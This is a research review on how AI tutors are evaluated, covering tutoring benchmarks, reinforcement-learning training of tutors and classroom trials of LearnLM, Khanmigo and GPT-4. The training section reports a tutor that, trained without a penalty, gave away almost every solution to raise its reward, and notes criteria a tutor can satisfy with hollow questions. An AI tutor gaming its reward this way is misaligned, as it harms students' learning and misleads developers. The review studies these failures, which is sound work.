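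In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) conclude that the ability to solve problems is necessary but not sufficient for good tutoring. They had models write short tutorials for illustrated school science questions, and GPT-4o, playing a student, rated the tutorials from 1 to 5. CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly but scored 2.3 for its tutorials, while GPT-4o answered 87% correctly and scored 4.9.

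This shows that a model can answer well and still tutor badly, though CogVLM2 may have seen some of the questions in training. The claim that a model must solve problems well to tutor well has less support, because the study tested few models that solve problems poorly. GPT-4o also gave its own tutorials the highest average rating, which may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

One example raises doubts about what the ratings measure. Asked which bird's beak is adapted for tearing meat, a small Qwen model correctly answers "bateleur", an eagle, but doesn't provide a tutorial. After one kind of training on preferred tutorials, the same model gives a neatly organised explanation but wrongly tells the student that the roseate spoonbill, a wading bird, has a beak for tearing meat. The model's average rating nevertheless rose from 1.7 to 3.1 with this training.

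Abdulsalam and Aroyehun are more optimistic about large models. They reanalysed 2,444 replies from the BEA data, adding up the labels on the four dimensions and comparing tutors on the same student messages. Expert tutors scored well above novices, and the larger language models came close to the experts on average. But Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, also did consistently well, so size alone can't explain the scores. The total leaves out whether a reply reveals the answer, so a model that located the mistake, explained it and then finished the problem would lose little or nothing for doing so.

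*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) tested three models on 75 real tutoring situations, removing different pieces of context, such as the student's errors, and collecting 1,350 suggestions for what the tutor should do next. Suggestions from Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, were rated highest for sound teaching, while GPT-4o's tended to be too direct. However, GPT-4o followed formatting instructions much more reliably than Llama.

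### Models, prompts and criteria

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers instructed the models. In MathTutorBench, a detailed prompt raised the share of GPT-4o's replies that beat the teacher's from 50% to 82%, a bigger change than the difference between most of the general models. The prompt instructed models to nudge students, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them, which closely matches what the reward model was trained to score highly. GPT-4o could apparently already tutor this way but needed explicit instructions to do so.

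The choice of criteria matters at least as much. With the short prompt, the reward model scored Llama 3.2 3B's replies above the teachers' 64% of the time. On a separate task, when a student had already proposed a wrong answer, Llama found the right one only 13% of the time. A tutor that can't solve the student's problem can still write an encouraging question that looks like good teaching. A score that rewards questions and hints may not fall even if that question misleads the student.

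Human raters may also respond to features other than the quality of the teaching. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun found that replies which pressed the student to check an answer got higher ratings, as one would hope. Varied vocabulary was about as strongly associated with higher ratings, while polite language had a weak negative association. Varied wording might come with fuller explanations, so this doesn't prove bias, but a developer who trained a tutor on these ratings might get more varied wording without better help.

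Solving ability seems necessary but not sufficient for good tutoring. A tutor needs some of it to judge a student's work, but current leading models have more than enough for most school mathematics. Beyond that point, their instructions and training probably matter more than further gains in solving ability. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% on the TutorBench leaderboard, slightly below the older GPT-5 at 55.3%.

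### Training a tutor with rewards

If tutoring depends on training, developers could train models specifically to tutor. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high reward. The tutor was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a Llama model played the student. For each problem, the two held eight complete conversations of up to 16 turns.

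After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is $r_{\text{sol}}$. Model judges also checked the whole conversation for answer leakage and helpfulness, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepted it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that the judges reject.

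Suppose the student solves the problem 75% of the time after good hints and 100% of the time after the tutor gives the answer. Good hints score 0.75, and giving the answer scores $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for giving it. The tutor therefore scores higher by giving the answer whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.25, including when there is no penalty.

The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems. They measured how much the conversation raised the student's success rate and had a different model check for leaked solutions. They also rated the quality of the replies with the reward model from MathTutorBench, which they had not used in training.

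| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution (%) | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| Trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| Trained with $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

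The tutor trained without a penalty gave away nearly every solution. A larger penalty generally reduced leakage and raised rated quality but also lowered the student's success. The penalty controls this trade-off only roughly, since the student's success rose by 29.1 points with $\lambda = 1.25$, more than with the smaller penalty of 0.75.

The success rate is a weak measure of teaching because the student attempts the same problem with the conversation still available, so it can copy a leaked answer. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the tutor leaked the solution in 5.4% of conversations. Even if every leak turned certain failure into certain success, copying would account for only 5.4 points of the 21.2-point rise. But GPT-4o leaked in 35.2% of conversations, so copying could explain its entire rise of 33.1 points. These limits hold only if the judge found every leak. Some tutors also came close to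 leaking by asking questions such as "2+3=?", which leave the student almost nothing to do.

LearnLM was rated highest for quality but barely helped the simulated student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may avoid revealing answers so strictly that it fails students who need more direct help. The result also shows that rated quality can be a poor predictor of whether a student can then solve the problem, at least for this simulated student.

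Part of the conflict between success and quality comes from the measures themselves. The reward model learned to score replies higher when they reveal no part of the solution, so a tutor that reveals a step tends to lose quality points even when the student needs it.

The experiment also suggests that a model can become a better tutor, by these measures, while losing almost none of its ability to solve problems. One version of the trained tutor solved 86.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 86.8% before training. The result depends on the training method, since ordinary training on example conversations that the judges had accepted reduced the score to 79.5%. No real students took part, and a single simulated student can't represent the many ways in which people misunderstand mathematics.

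### When to help and when to hold back

Most of these measures treat certain behaviours as good in every situation. A model can therefore score well by always asking a question and never giving the answer, even when the student is completely lost. *TutorMoments-Preview* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether a tutor can identify which kind of help a student needs.

Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between scaffolding (temporary help that makes the next step manageable) and rigor (a push toward deeper thinking). Several teachers judged each moment, and the majority view became the reference label. The benchmark has 520 of these moments, split evenly between the two labels. A model receives the conversation up to that point and replies in place of the human tutor. Its score is the share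 of moments in which it did what the teachers thought the student needed and did not give too much help.

When the prompt only told models to use what they knew about great tutoring, they tended to over-help and rarely pushed students to think harder. A second prompt, which explained the choice between support and rigor, raised every score, though models still differed widely in how reliably they adjusted. Developers can therefore reduce over-helping with better instructions, but a model told to adapt may still not recognise when it should.

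Ai2 also measures how much a tutor's behaviour changes between the two kinds of moment. If $S(a)$ and $R(a)$ are the shares of its moves of type $a$ in scaffolding and rigor moments, the measure is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left[S(a)\log\frac{S(a)}{R(a)} + R(a)\log\frac{R(a)}{S(a)}\right].$$

A tutor that mixes hints, questions and explanations in the same proportions everywhere gets zero on this measure, however good each reply is. A high value doesn't mean the tutor changes the mix in the right direction, so the measure is useful only alongside the scores for appropriate help.

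The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for appropriate scaffolding and 0.182 for appropriate rigor, the two main scores, for an average of 0.32. A tutor that always gave the right amount of support but never pushed for harder thinking would average 0.5. The human tutors avoided excessive help in about half of the moments (0.496).

The human scores understate how well the human tutors teach, because the teachers deliberately picked moments when the tutoring could have gone better. If a tutor handled 900 out of 1,000 moments well and the benchmark included only the other 100, the tutor would score zero. A language model that replied at the same 100 moments would not have this disadvantage, because nobody had selected them for its mistakes. A model that scores above 0.32 has done better than people did at some of their weaker moments. To show that it tutors better than they do, researchers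 would have to choose the moments without looking at how the human tutor responded.

### Single replies from longer conversations

Even when the moments are well chosen, a single reply shows little of what a tutor does over a whole lesson. After asking a probing question, a good tutor uses the student's answer to choose what to explain, while a poor one may just ask another question. A benchmark that stops after the first question can't be used to distinguish them.

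OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through a problem in short exchanges, scored 46.9% on TutorBench, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Srinivasa and colleagues found that many of its replies met fewer of the criteria because they gave only part of an explanation and ended with a question. Penalizing such replies is a flaw in the test, since giving too much content at once is one of the most common faults of real educational chatbots. But study mode deserved some of its low marks. In one case, it called a student's solution solid when the solution contained an error that GPT-5 found.

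Longer conversations also seem harder for models. In MathTutorBench, the share of Llama 3.1 70B's replies that beat the teacher's fell from 63% to 49% when the preceding conversations were longer, averaging almost six turns. LearnLM's share stayed about the same, at 64% and 66%. Macina and colleagues think simple questioning stops working after a few turns.

About three-quarters of the conversations in the BEA development data come from MathDial, in which human teachers tutored simulated students. Simulated students usually keep answering, while real ones may get frustrated, guess or leave. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) partly addresses this by testing 11 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cases from published research about students with challenging behaviour. A tutor may need to deal with that behaviour before a hint about the mathematics can help.

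## Whether the scores predict learning

Most tutoring benchmarks stop once the tutor has replied. Finding out whether the reply helped requires a trial with students, and such trials measure at least four outcomes. For example, if a tutor replies to the student who forgot to multiply the 2 by 3 in $3(x-2) = 2x+5$, she may like the reply and rate it highly. She may use it to revise her first line. She may get the right answer, 11. A week later, she may also solve $4(y-3) = y+9$ by herself, and only this last outcome is a learning gain.

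Students can like a reply and ignore it, or copy an answer without learning the method, so developers have good reason to measure these outcomes separately. Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs a practice website with an AI tutor called Khanmigo, tracks how actively students take part in a conversation and whether they get the next problem on the same skill right without help. The second measure is much closer to learning than a rating is. But the next problem comes in the same session, and a student who can repeat a method after two minutes may have forgotten it by the following week.

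### Good feedback that students don't use

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined what students did with an AI tutor's feedback in a large introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. A program tests students' code as soon as they submit it. If any test fails, the tutor writes feedback, and the student can resubmit as often as they like without penalty.

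The study covers 10,235 submissions to ten problems that the course set in both autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. The tutors in both years ran on GPT-4. The 2024 tutor received the problem, the student's code and earlier attempts, and the test results. The 2025 tutor also had to pick likely misconceptions from a list the instructors wrote and address those misconceptions in its feedback.

GPT-4.1 rated the feedback on the eight dimensions of MRBench. Both tutors met each criterion in at least 88% of their messages, and their rates never differed by more than six percentage points. Judged only by these ratings, the tutors would seem about equally good.

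The same judge then compared each student's code before and after the feedback. For every sentence of feedback, it decided whether the sentence had influenced the student's changes and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. If a message has $M$ sentences, of which the student uses $R$ and applies $S$ correctly, then

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{R}{M}, \qquad \text{success} = \frac{S}{R}.$$

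If a student uses three of a message's four sentences and applies two of them correctly, the message has a relevance of 75% and a success of 67%.

| Assignment | Relevance, 2024 tutor (%) | Relevance, 2025 tutor (%) | Success, 2024 tutor (%) | Success, 2025 tutor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 82.5 | 26.3 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 32.6 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 82.4 | 49.0 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 86.3 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
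| 5 | 64.0 | 84.9 | 47.7 | 52.7 |

Students used more of the 2025 tutor's feedback on every assignment, by 9 to 21 points. Their success with it rose a lot on the first two assignments, fell on the fourth, and showed no reliable difference on the other two.

The difference in use may not be entirely due to the tutor. The two tutors taught different students, and those in the later course had another year to get used to chatbots. The judge also had to infer from the code whether the feedback had influenced the student. If a student fixes a line because a test failed, and the feedback also mentions that line, the judge may count the feedback as used. More specific feedback would produce more of these coincidences.

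Students could also rate the feedback, and did so for about 38% of submissions. Their ratings were more closely related to how they had used the feedback than to its rated teaching quality. One likely reason is that the top student rating was "helpful, all fixed", so the scale partly recorded whether the code worked afterwards. Another is that the quality ratings hardly varied. For example, every message from both tutors had an acceptable tone, so tone could not have predicted anything.

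The study by Niousha and colleagues is good evidence that ratings of teaching quality can saturate, as accuracy scores do. They did not test what students could do without the tutor, and they do not claim that perceived helpfulness reflects learning.

### LearnLM in British classrooms

A trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi did include a test on new problems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes how 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools used the platform in May and June 2025. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and then retried it. Some pupils always got a prewritten Eedi hint for their specific mistake. The others had an online chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor reviewed every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the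 pupil saw it.

| Outcome | Written hint (%) | Human tutor (%) | Supervised LearnLM (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second attempt at the same question | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 33.3 |
| At least one correct answer on the topic after the help | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 66.7 |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 | 25.0 |

Pupils helped by human tutors scored about 26 points higher than pupils given hints on a second attempt at the same question, but only 4.5 points higher on the next topic. If the trial had stopped at the second attempt, tutoring would have looked far more valuable. Some of the drop is expected, because the next topic also involves new material.

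LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with a 95% credible interval of −1.4 to +12.4. Under the trial's statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. This result is encouraging, but the true difference could be anything from a large advantage to none. The 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

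Eedi suspects that LearnLM did well because it was instructed to ask pupils to find their own mistakes, while the experienced human tutors tended to diagnose the misconception quickly and fix it. That fits the fencing experiment, in which a Socratic tutor did better than written explanations. But the trial did not test LearnLM with different instructions, so it cannot confirm the idea. LearnLM also received a description of the misconception behind each wrong answer, so it did not have to work out what the pupil was thinking, which is difficult for models.

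### What the human supervisors changed

The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters, often to remove an emoji. That is a high rate for single messages, but a conversation contains several. If a conversation had five messages from LearnLM and the larger edits fell independently, only

$$0.764^5 \approx 26\%$$

of conversations would have reached the pupil more or less as LearnLM wrote them.

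The edits also changed things that could affect learning. About 44% of them changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. Another 20% or so adjusted the tone. Without a supervisor, some of these pupils might have stopped replying. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own, but no pupil in the trial used LearnLM without a supervisor.

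Supervision also makes it hard to know how much LearnLM's mistakes would matter. The tutors found five factual errors when they went back over the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. That count leaves out any error a tutor approved without noticing. No More Marking, a British assessment company, points out that the tutors removed the errors they caught, so the results don't include any effect those errors would have had on pupils. It also argues that a low error rate adds up. At the rate in this trial, an AI tutor that sent 50 messages a lesson would make an error about every 14 lessons. Experiments with planted errors suggest that learners would miss most of these errors.

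The trial is better evidence for the closely supervised tutoring it tested than for tutoring with less supervision. In KRDO's report, Eedi's Bibi Groot suggests that AI could be a "front line" tutor, with a person stepping in when a misconception persists or a pupil derails the conversation. Pupils would then have less supervision than they had in this trial, so that arrangement needs its own trial.

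The trial could not measure gains over a year either, because the same pupil might talk to a person in one session and LearnLM in the next. Eedi has planned a British trial of long-term gains and another in American school districts.

### Two studies from Cambridge

Two reports from Cambridge in late 2026 were less favourable to AI tutors. They almost certainly describe separate studies, despite their very similar headlines. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, of the university's Faculty of Education, published a trial in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* about students' effort and responses to difficulty. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and examinations organisation, announced its own study of how quickly, accurately and effectively AI teaches mathematics.

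*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the design of the first study. About 150 students aged 16 to 18 at a sixth-form college worked on eight mathematics questions in two sections. The questions were meant to be harder than these students could be expected to answer. The researchers randomly assigned each student help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo, or the internet. According to *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report on the results in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报, each section lasted 20 minutes, the search engine had its AI features switched off, and both the teacher and the AI tutor gave hints without giving answers.

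Students with the teacher solved the most questions and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two sections. After the second section, students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort than those with the teacher. The share who felt stressed was 5.8% with the teacher, 19.2% with the AI tutor and 32% with the search engine. These percentages match 3 of 52, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50 students, so the teacher and AI tutor groups differed by seven students. The groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to take on difficult questions afterwards.

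More effort may mean that the AI tutor kept students trying, or that they had to work harder to get less out of it. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the paper, quotes its conclusion that an AI tutor may "sustain engagement" without providing all the scaffolding that a person does.

The students had their teacher, tutor or search engine throughout, so the number of questions they solved measures success with help. A teacher who gives stronger hints will raise that number whether or not the students learn more. The students all came from one college, and nobody gave them new questions to solve alone the next day. The trial therefore shows that the teacher was more useful during the task, which is important, but it does not show that the students learned more.

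The other study bears more directly on accuracy. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", although the British government plans to provide such tutors to disadvantaged pupils.

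One would expect this pattern if accuracy were not enough for good teaching. But human tutoring differs from AI tutoring in more than the quality of the explanations. A person can notice that a student is tired, and many students find it harder to ignore a person than a chat window.

The Cambridge results do not contradict the Eedi trial. Eedi's pupils had short conversations about a single mistake on school-level material, and a person checked every message. Ennion's students worked on very hard problems, and no one checked the AI tutor's messages. Either difference could explain why one AI tutor did as well as human tutors and the other did not.

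### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known warning against judging a tutor by how well students do with its help comes from a study at a high school in Turkey. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) reported early results showing that students who prepared for mathematics tests with generative AI did worse than those who had not used it. Bastani and colleagues published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

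Nearly a thousand students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version of it, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

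Students with the ordinary chatbot did better in practice than students with no AI, but worse on the exam. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but had no clear effect on what students could do later, so even a very large gain on the problem at hand may predict little about learning.

The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, which suggests that it makes sense for benchmarks to penalise giving answers away. But its instructions also included the correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong. The safer tutor therefore gave away less and was more accurate, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

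### Tennessee middle schools and American college students

Two studies reported in 2026 pointed in opposite directions, with a small gain in Tennessee middle schools and lower grades among American college students.

In *One Click Away* (2026), Philip Oreopoulos of the University of Toronto and Nina Low of the consultancy Charles River Associates studied Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Over two school years, randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy and Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The schools had Khanmigo set up to coach pupils without giving them answers.

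Pupils in the Khanmigo group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, according to *One Click Away*, which is about three percentile ranks for a middling pupil. Not all of them took part fully, and the paper estimates that a full year of active participation would be worth 0.14. If the programme does nothing for pupils who don't take part, the two figures are related by

$$\text{effect of assignment} = \text{participation} \times \text{effect of full participation}.$$

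They therefore imply that the average pupil took part about half as much as intended.

Even the pupils who practised did not often talk to the tutor. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on only a third of their practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

The estimate of 0.14 therefore can't show how much Khanmigo's explanations help pupils learn. Khan Academy notes that the control group used other educational software, and that trials of mathematics practice software usually find effects of 0.05 to 0.20. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that access to Khanmigo added no benefit beyond practice on Khan Academy alone. This comparison seems to depend on earlier trials of Khan Academy, so it is weaker evidence than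 a direct test. But pupils rarely consulted Khanmigo, so it is unlikely to have added much.

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that an AI assistant undermined college students' engagement and grades, while a study of struggling middle-school pupils by the same researcher had more hopeful results. Lower engagement could reduce grades no matter how good the assistant's explanations were.

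The Tennessee and college studies differ in the students' age, the tutor and the setting, so neither result can be assumed to hold elsewhere.

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers a larger body of research and also advises against generalising broadly from the findings. Its collection had grown from 20 studies of cause and effect to 52 by its November update, but only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools.

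### Why the trials can't validate the benchmarks

A benchmark of teaching quality is useful if students learn more from tutors with higher scores. None of these trials tested whether they do. Niousha and colleagues rated the feedback but didn't measure learning. The trials that measured learning didn't compare tutors that differed only in the quality of their explanations.

How much students use a tutor can easily hide the quality of its explanations. Suppose better explanations would raise a pupil's score by 0.06 standard deviations if the pupil read one after every mistake. If pupils read them only 17% of the time, as the figure from Tennessee suggests, the gain would be about

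$$0.17 \times 0.06 \approx 0.01.$$

A trial would need more than 150,000 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The Tennessee result is therefore compatible with Khanmigo's explanations being anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

The people around an AI tutor also affect how much pupils learn. Researchers led by the Stanford SCALE Initiative assigned 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5 to an AI reading tutor, with or without a human tutor's support. According to The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors*, the human tutors encouraged the children, fixed technical problems and set expectations for the group. Any benefit from this support would appear as a difference in learning between the groups, even though both used the same AI tutor.

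Another Stanford trial tested Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that advised tutors instead of students by suggesting replies during live sessions. The National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford programme on tutoring, reports that achievement rose by an average of 9 percentage points among students whose tutors were less skilled. Those tutors could ignore a poor suggestion, so this result doesn't measure the quality of the suggestions.

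Course design also matters. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam. One group had only a textbook, another could use an AI tutor at any time, and a third could use it only after reading on their own. As the title indicates, the tutor improved learning. However, the study varied when students could ask for help, not how good the help was.

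The trials offer some guidance on particular criteria. The exam losses in Turkey support the rule against giving answers away. But the pupils in Tennessee had a tutor that followed this rule, and they mostly didn't use it. Withholding answers may help students who keep working with the tutor but lead others to quit. A benchmark that scores one reply at a time can measure only the first effect.

The results for LearnLM also give a reason not to replace real students with simulated ones. In the training experiments by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, one version of LearnLM was rated highest for quality but barely helped a simulated student. In British classrooms, pupils who talked to a supervised version corrected their mistake 93% of the time. The versions and instructions differed, and supervision helped, but nobody could have predicted the classroom result from the simulated one.

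### A trial that would isolate explanation quality

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* comes closest to the comparison that benchmarks need. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used the same practice platform, NUMI, with or without AI support. The researchers randomly assigned the support, one of two topics, and whether students had to master one level before moving on. A week later, students took a test on material they had practised and material they had not.

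According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, students without AI could read a worked solution after a mistake, while the AI tutor took students through the mistake one step at a time. The researchers think the AI helped because a student can easily skim a worked solution without finding out what went wrong. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more accurate on those they attempted. The two kinds of help therefore differed in how long they took, how many questions students practised and how much students had to do, as well as in how well they explained the mathematics.

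A trial of explanation quality alone would have to hold those things constant. Teachers would first collect common mistakes on one topic and write two replies to each. Both replies would be sound and about equally long, and would reveal the same amount of the solution. Raters using a benchmark's criteria would have scored one much higher than the other. The platform would randomly assign each student to the higher-rated or the lower-rated replies for the whole topic, because if a student saw both kinds, it would be impossible to tell which had affected a later test.

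Every student would do the same problems for the same length of time and would have to respond to each reply before continuing. No one would edit the replies. The researchers would record whether students liked the replies, used them and solved the current problem, then test everyone without help on new problems a week or more later. The results would include students who had given up halfway, since otherwise a tutor that drove away its weakest students would appear to teach well. A third group that got only the correct answer would show whether either kind of explanation helped. Because both kinds of reply are sound, the trial would not have to teach anyone false mathematics.

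The trial would have to be fairly large. If about 60% of students answer a test question correctly, the number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,500 students per group if each answers one question, and fewer if the test is longer. NUMI's trial was large enough, so a trial of this size is feasible.

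Two levels of quality would show whether a large difference in score matters. Validating a benchmark would take replies from across its whole range. If $q_i$ is the benchmark score of the replies that student $i$ received, the researchers could estimate

$$\text{learning gain}_i = \alpha + \beta q_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the extra learning for each extra point of score and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else about the student. Random assignment is essential here. In ordinary use, a confused student may ask vaguer questions and get worse replies, which would make poor replies look more harmful than they are.

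Comparing a few finished tutors would be a poor substitute for a trial with random assignment. With eight tutors, the correlation between their benchmark scores and their students' gains would have to exceed about 0.7 to be confidently distinguished from chance, and the tutors would differ in many other ways. If a randomized trial found that $\beta$ was close to zero, developers would have little reason to train tutors to raise that score, even if the raters agreed closely on it.
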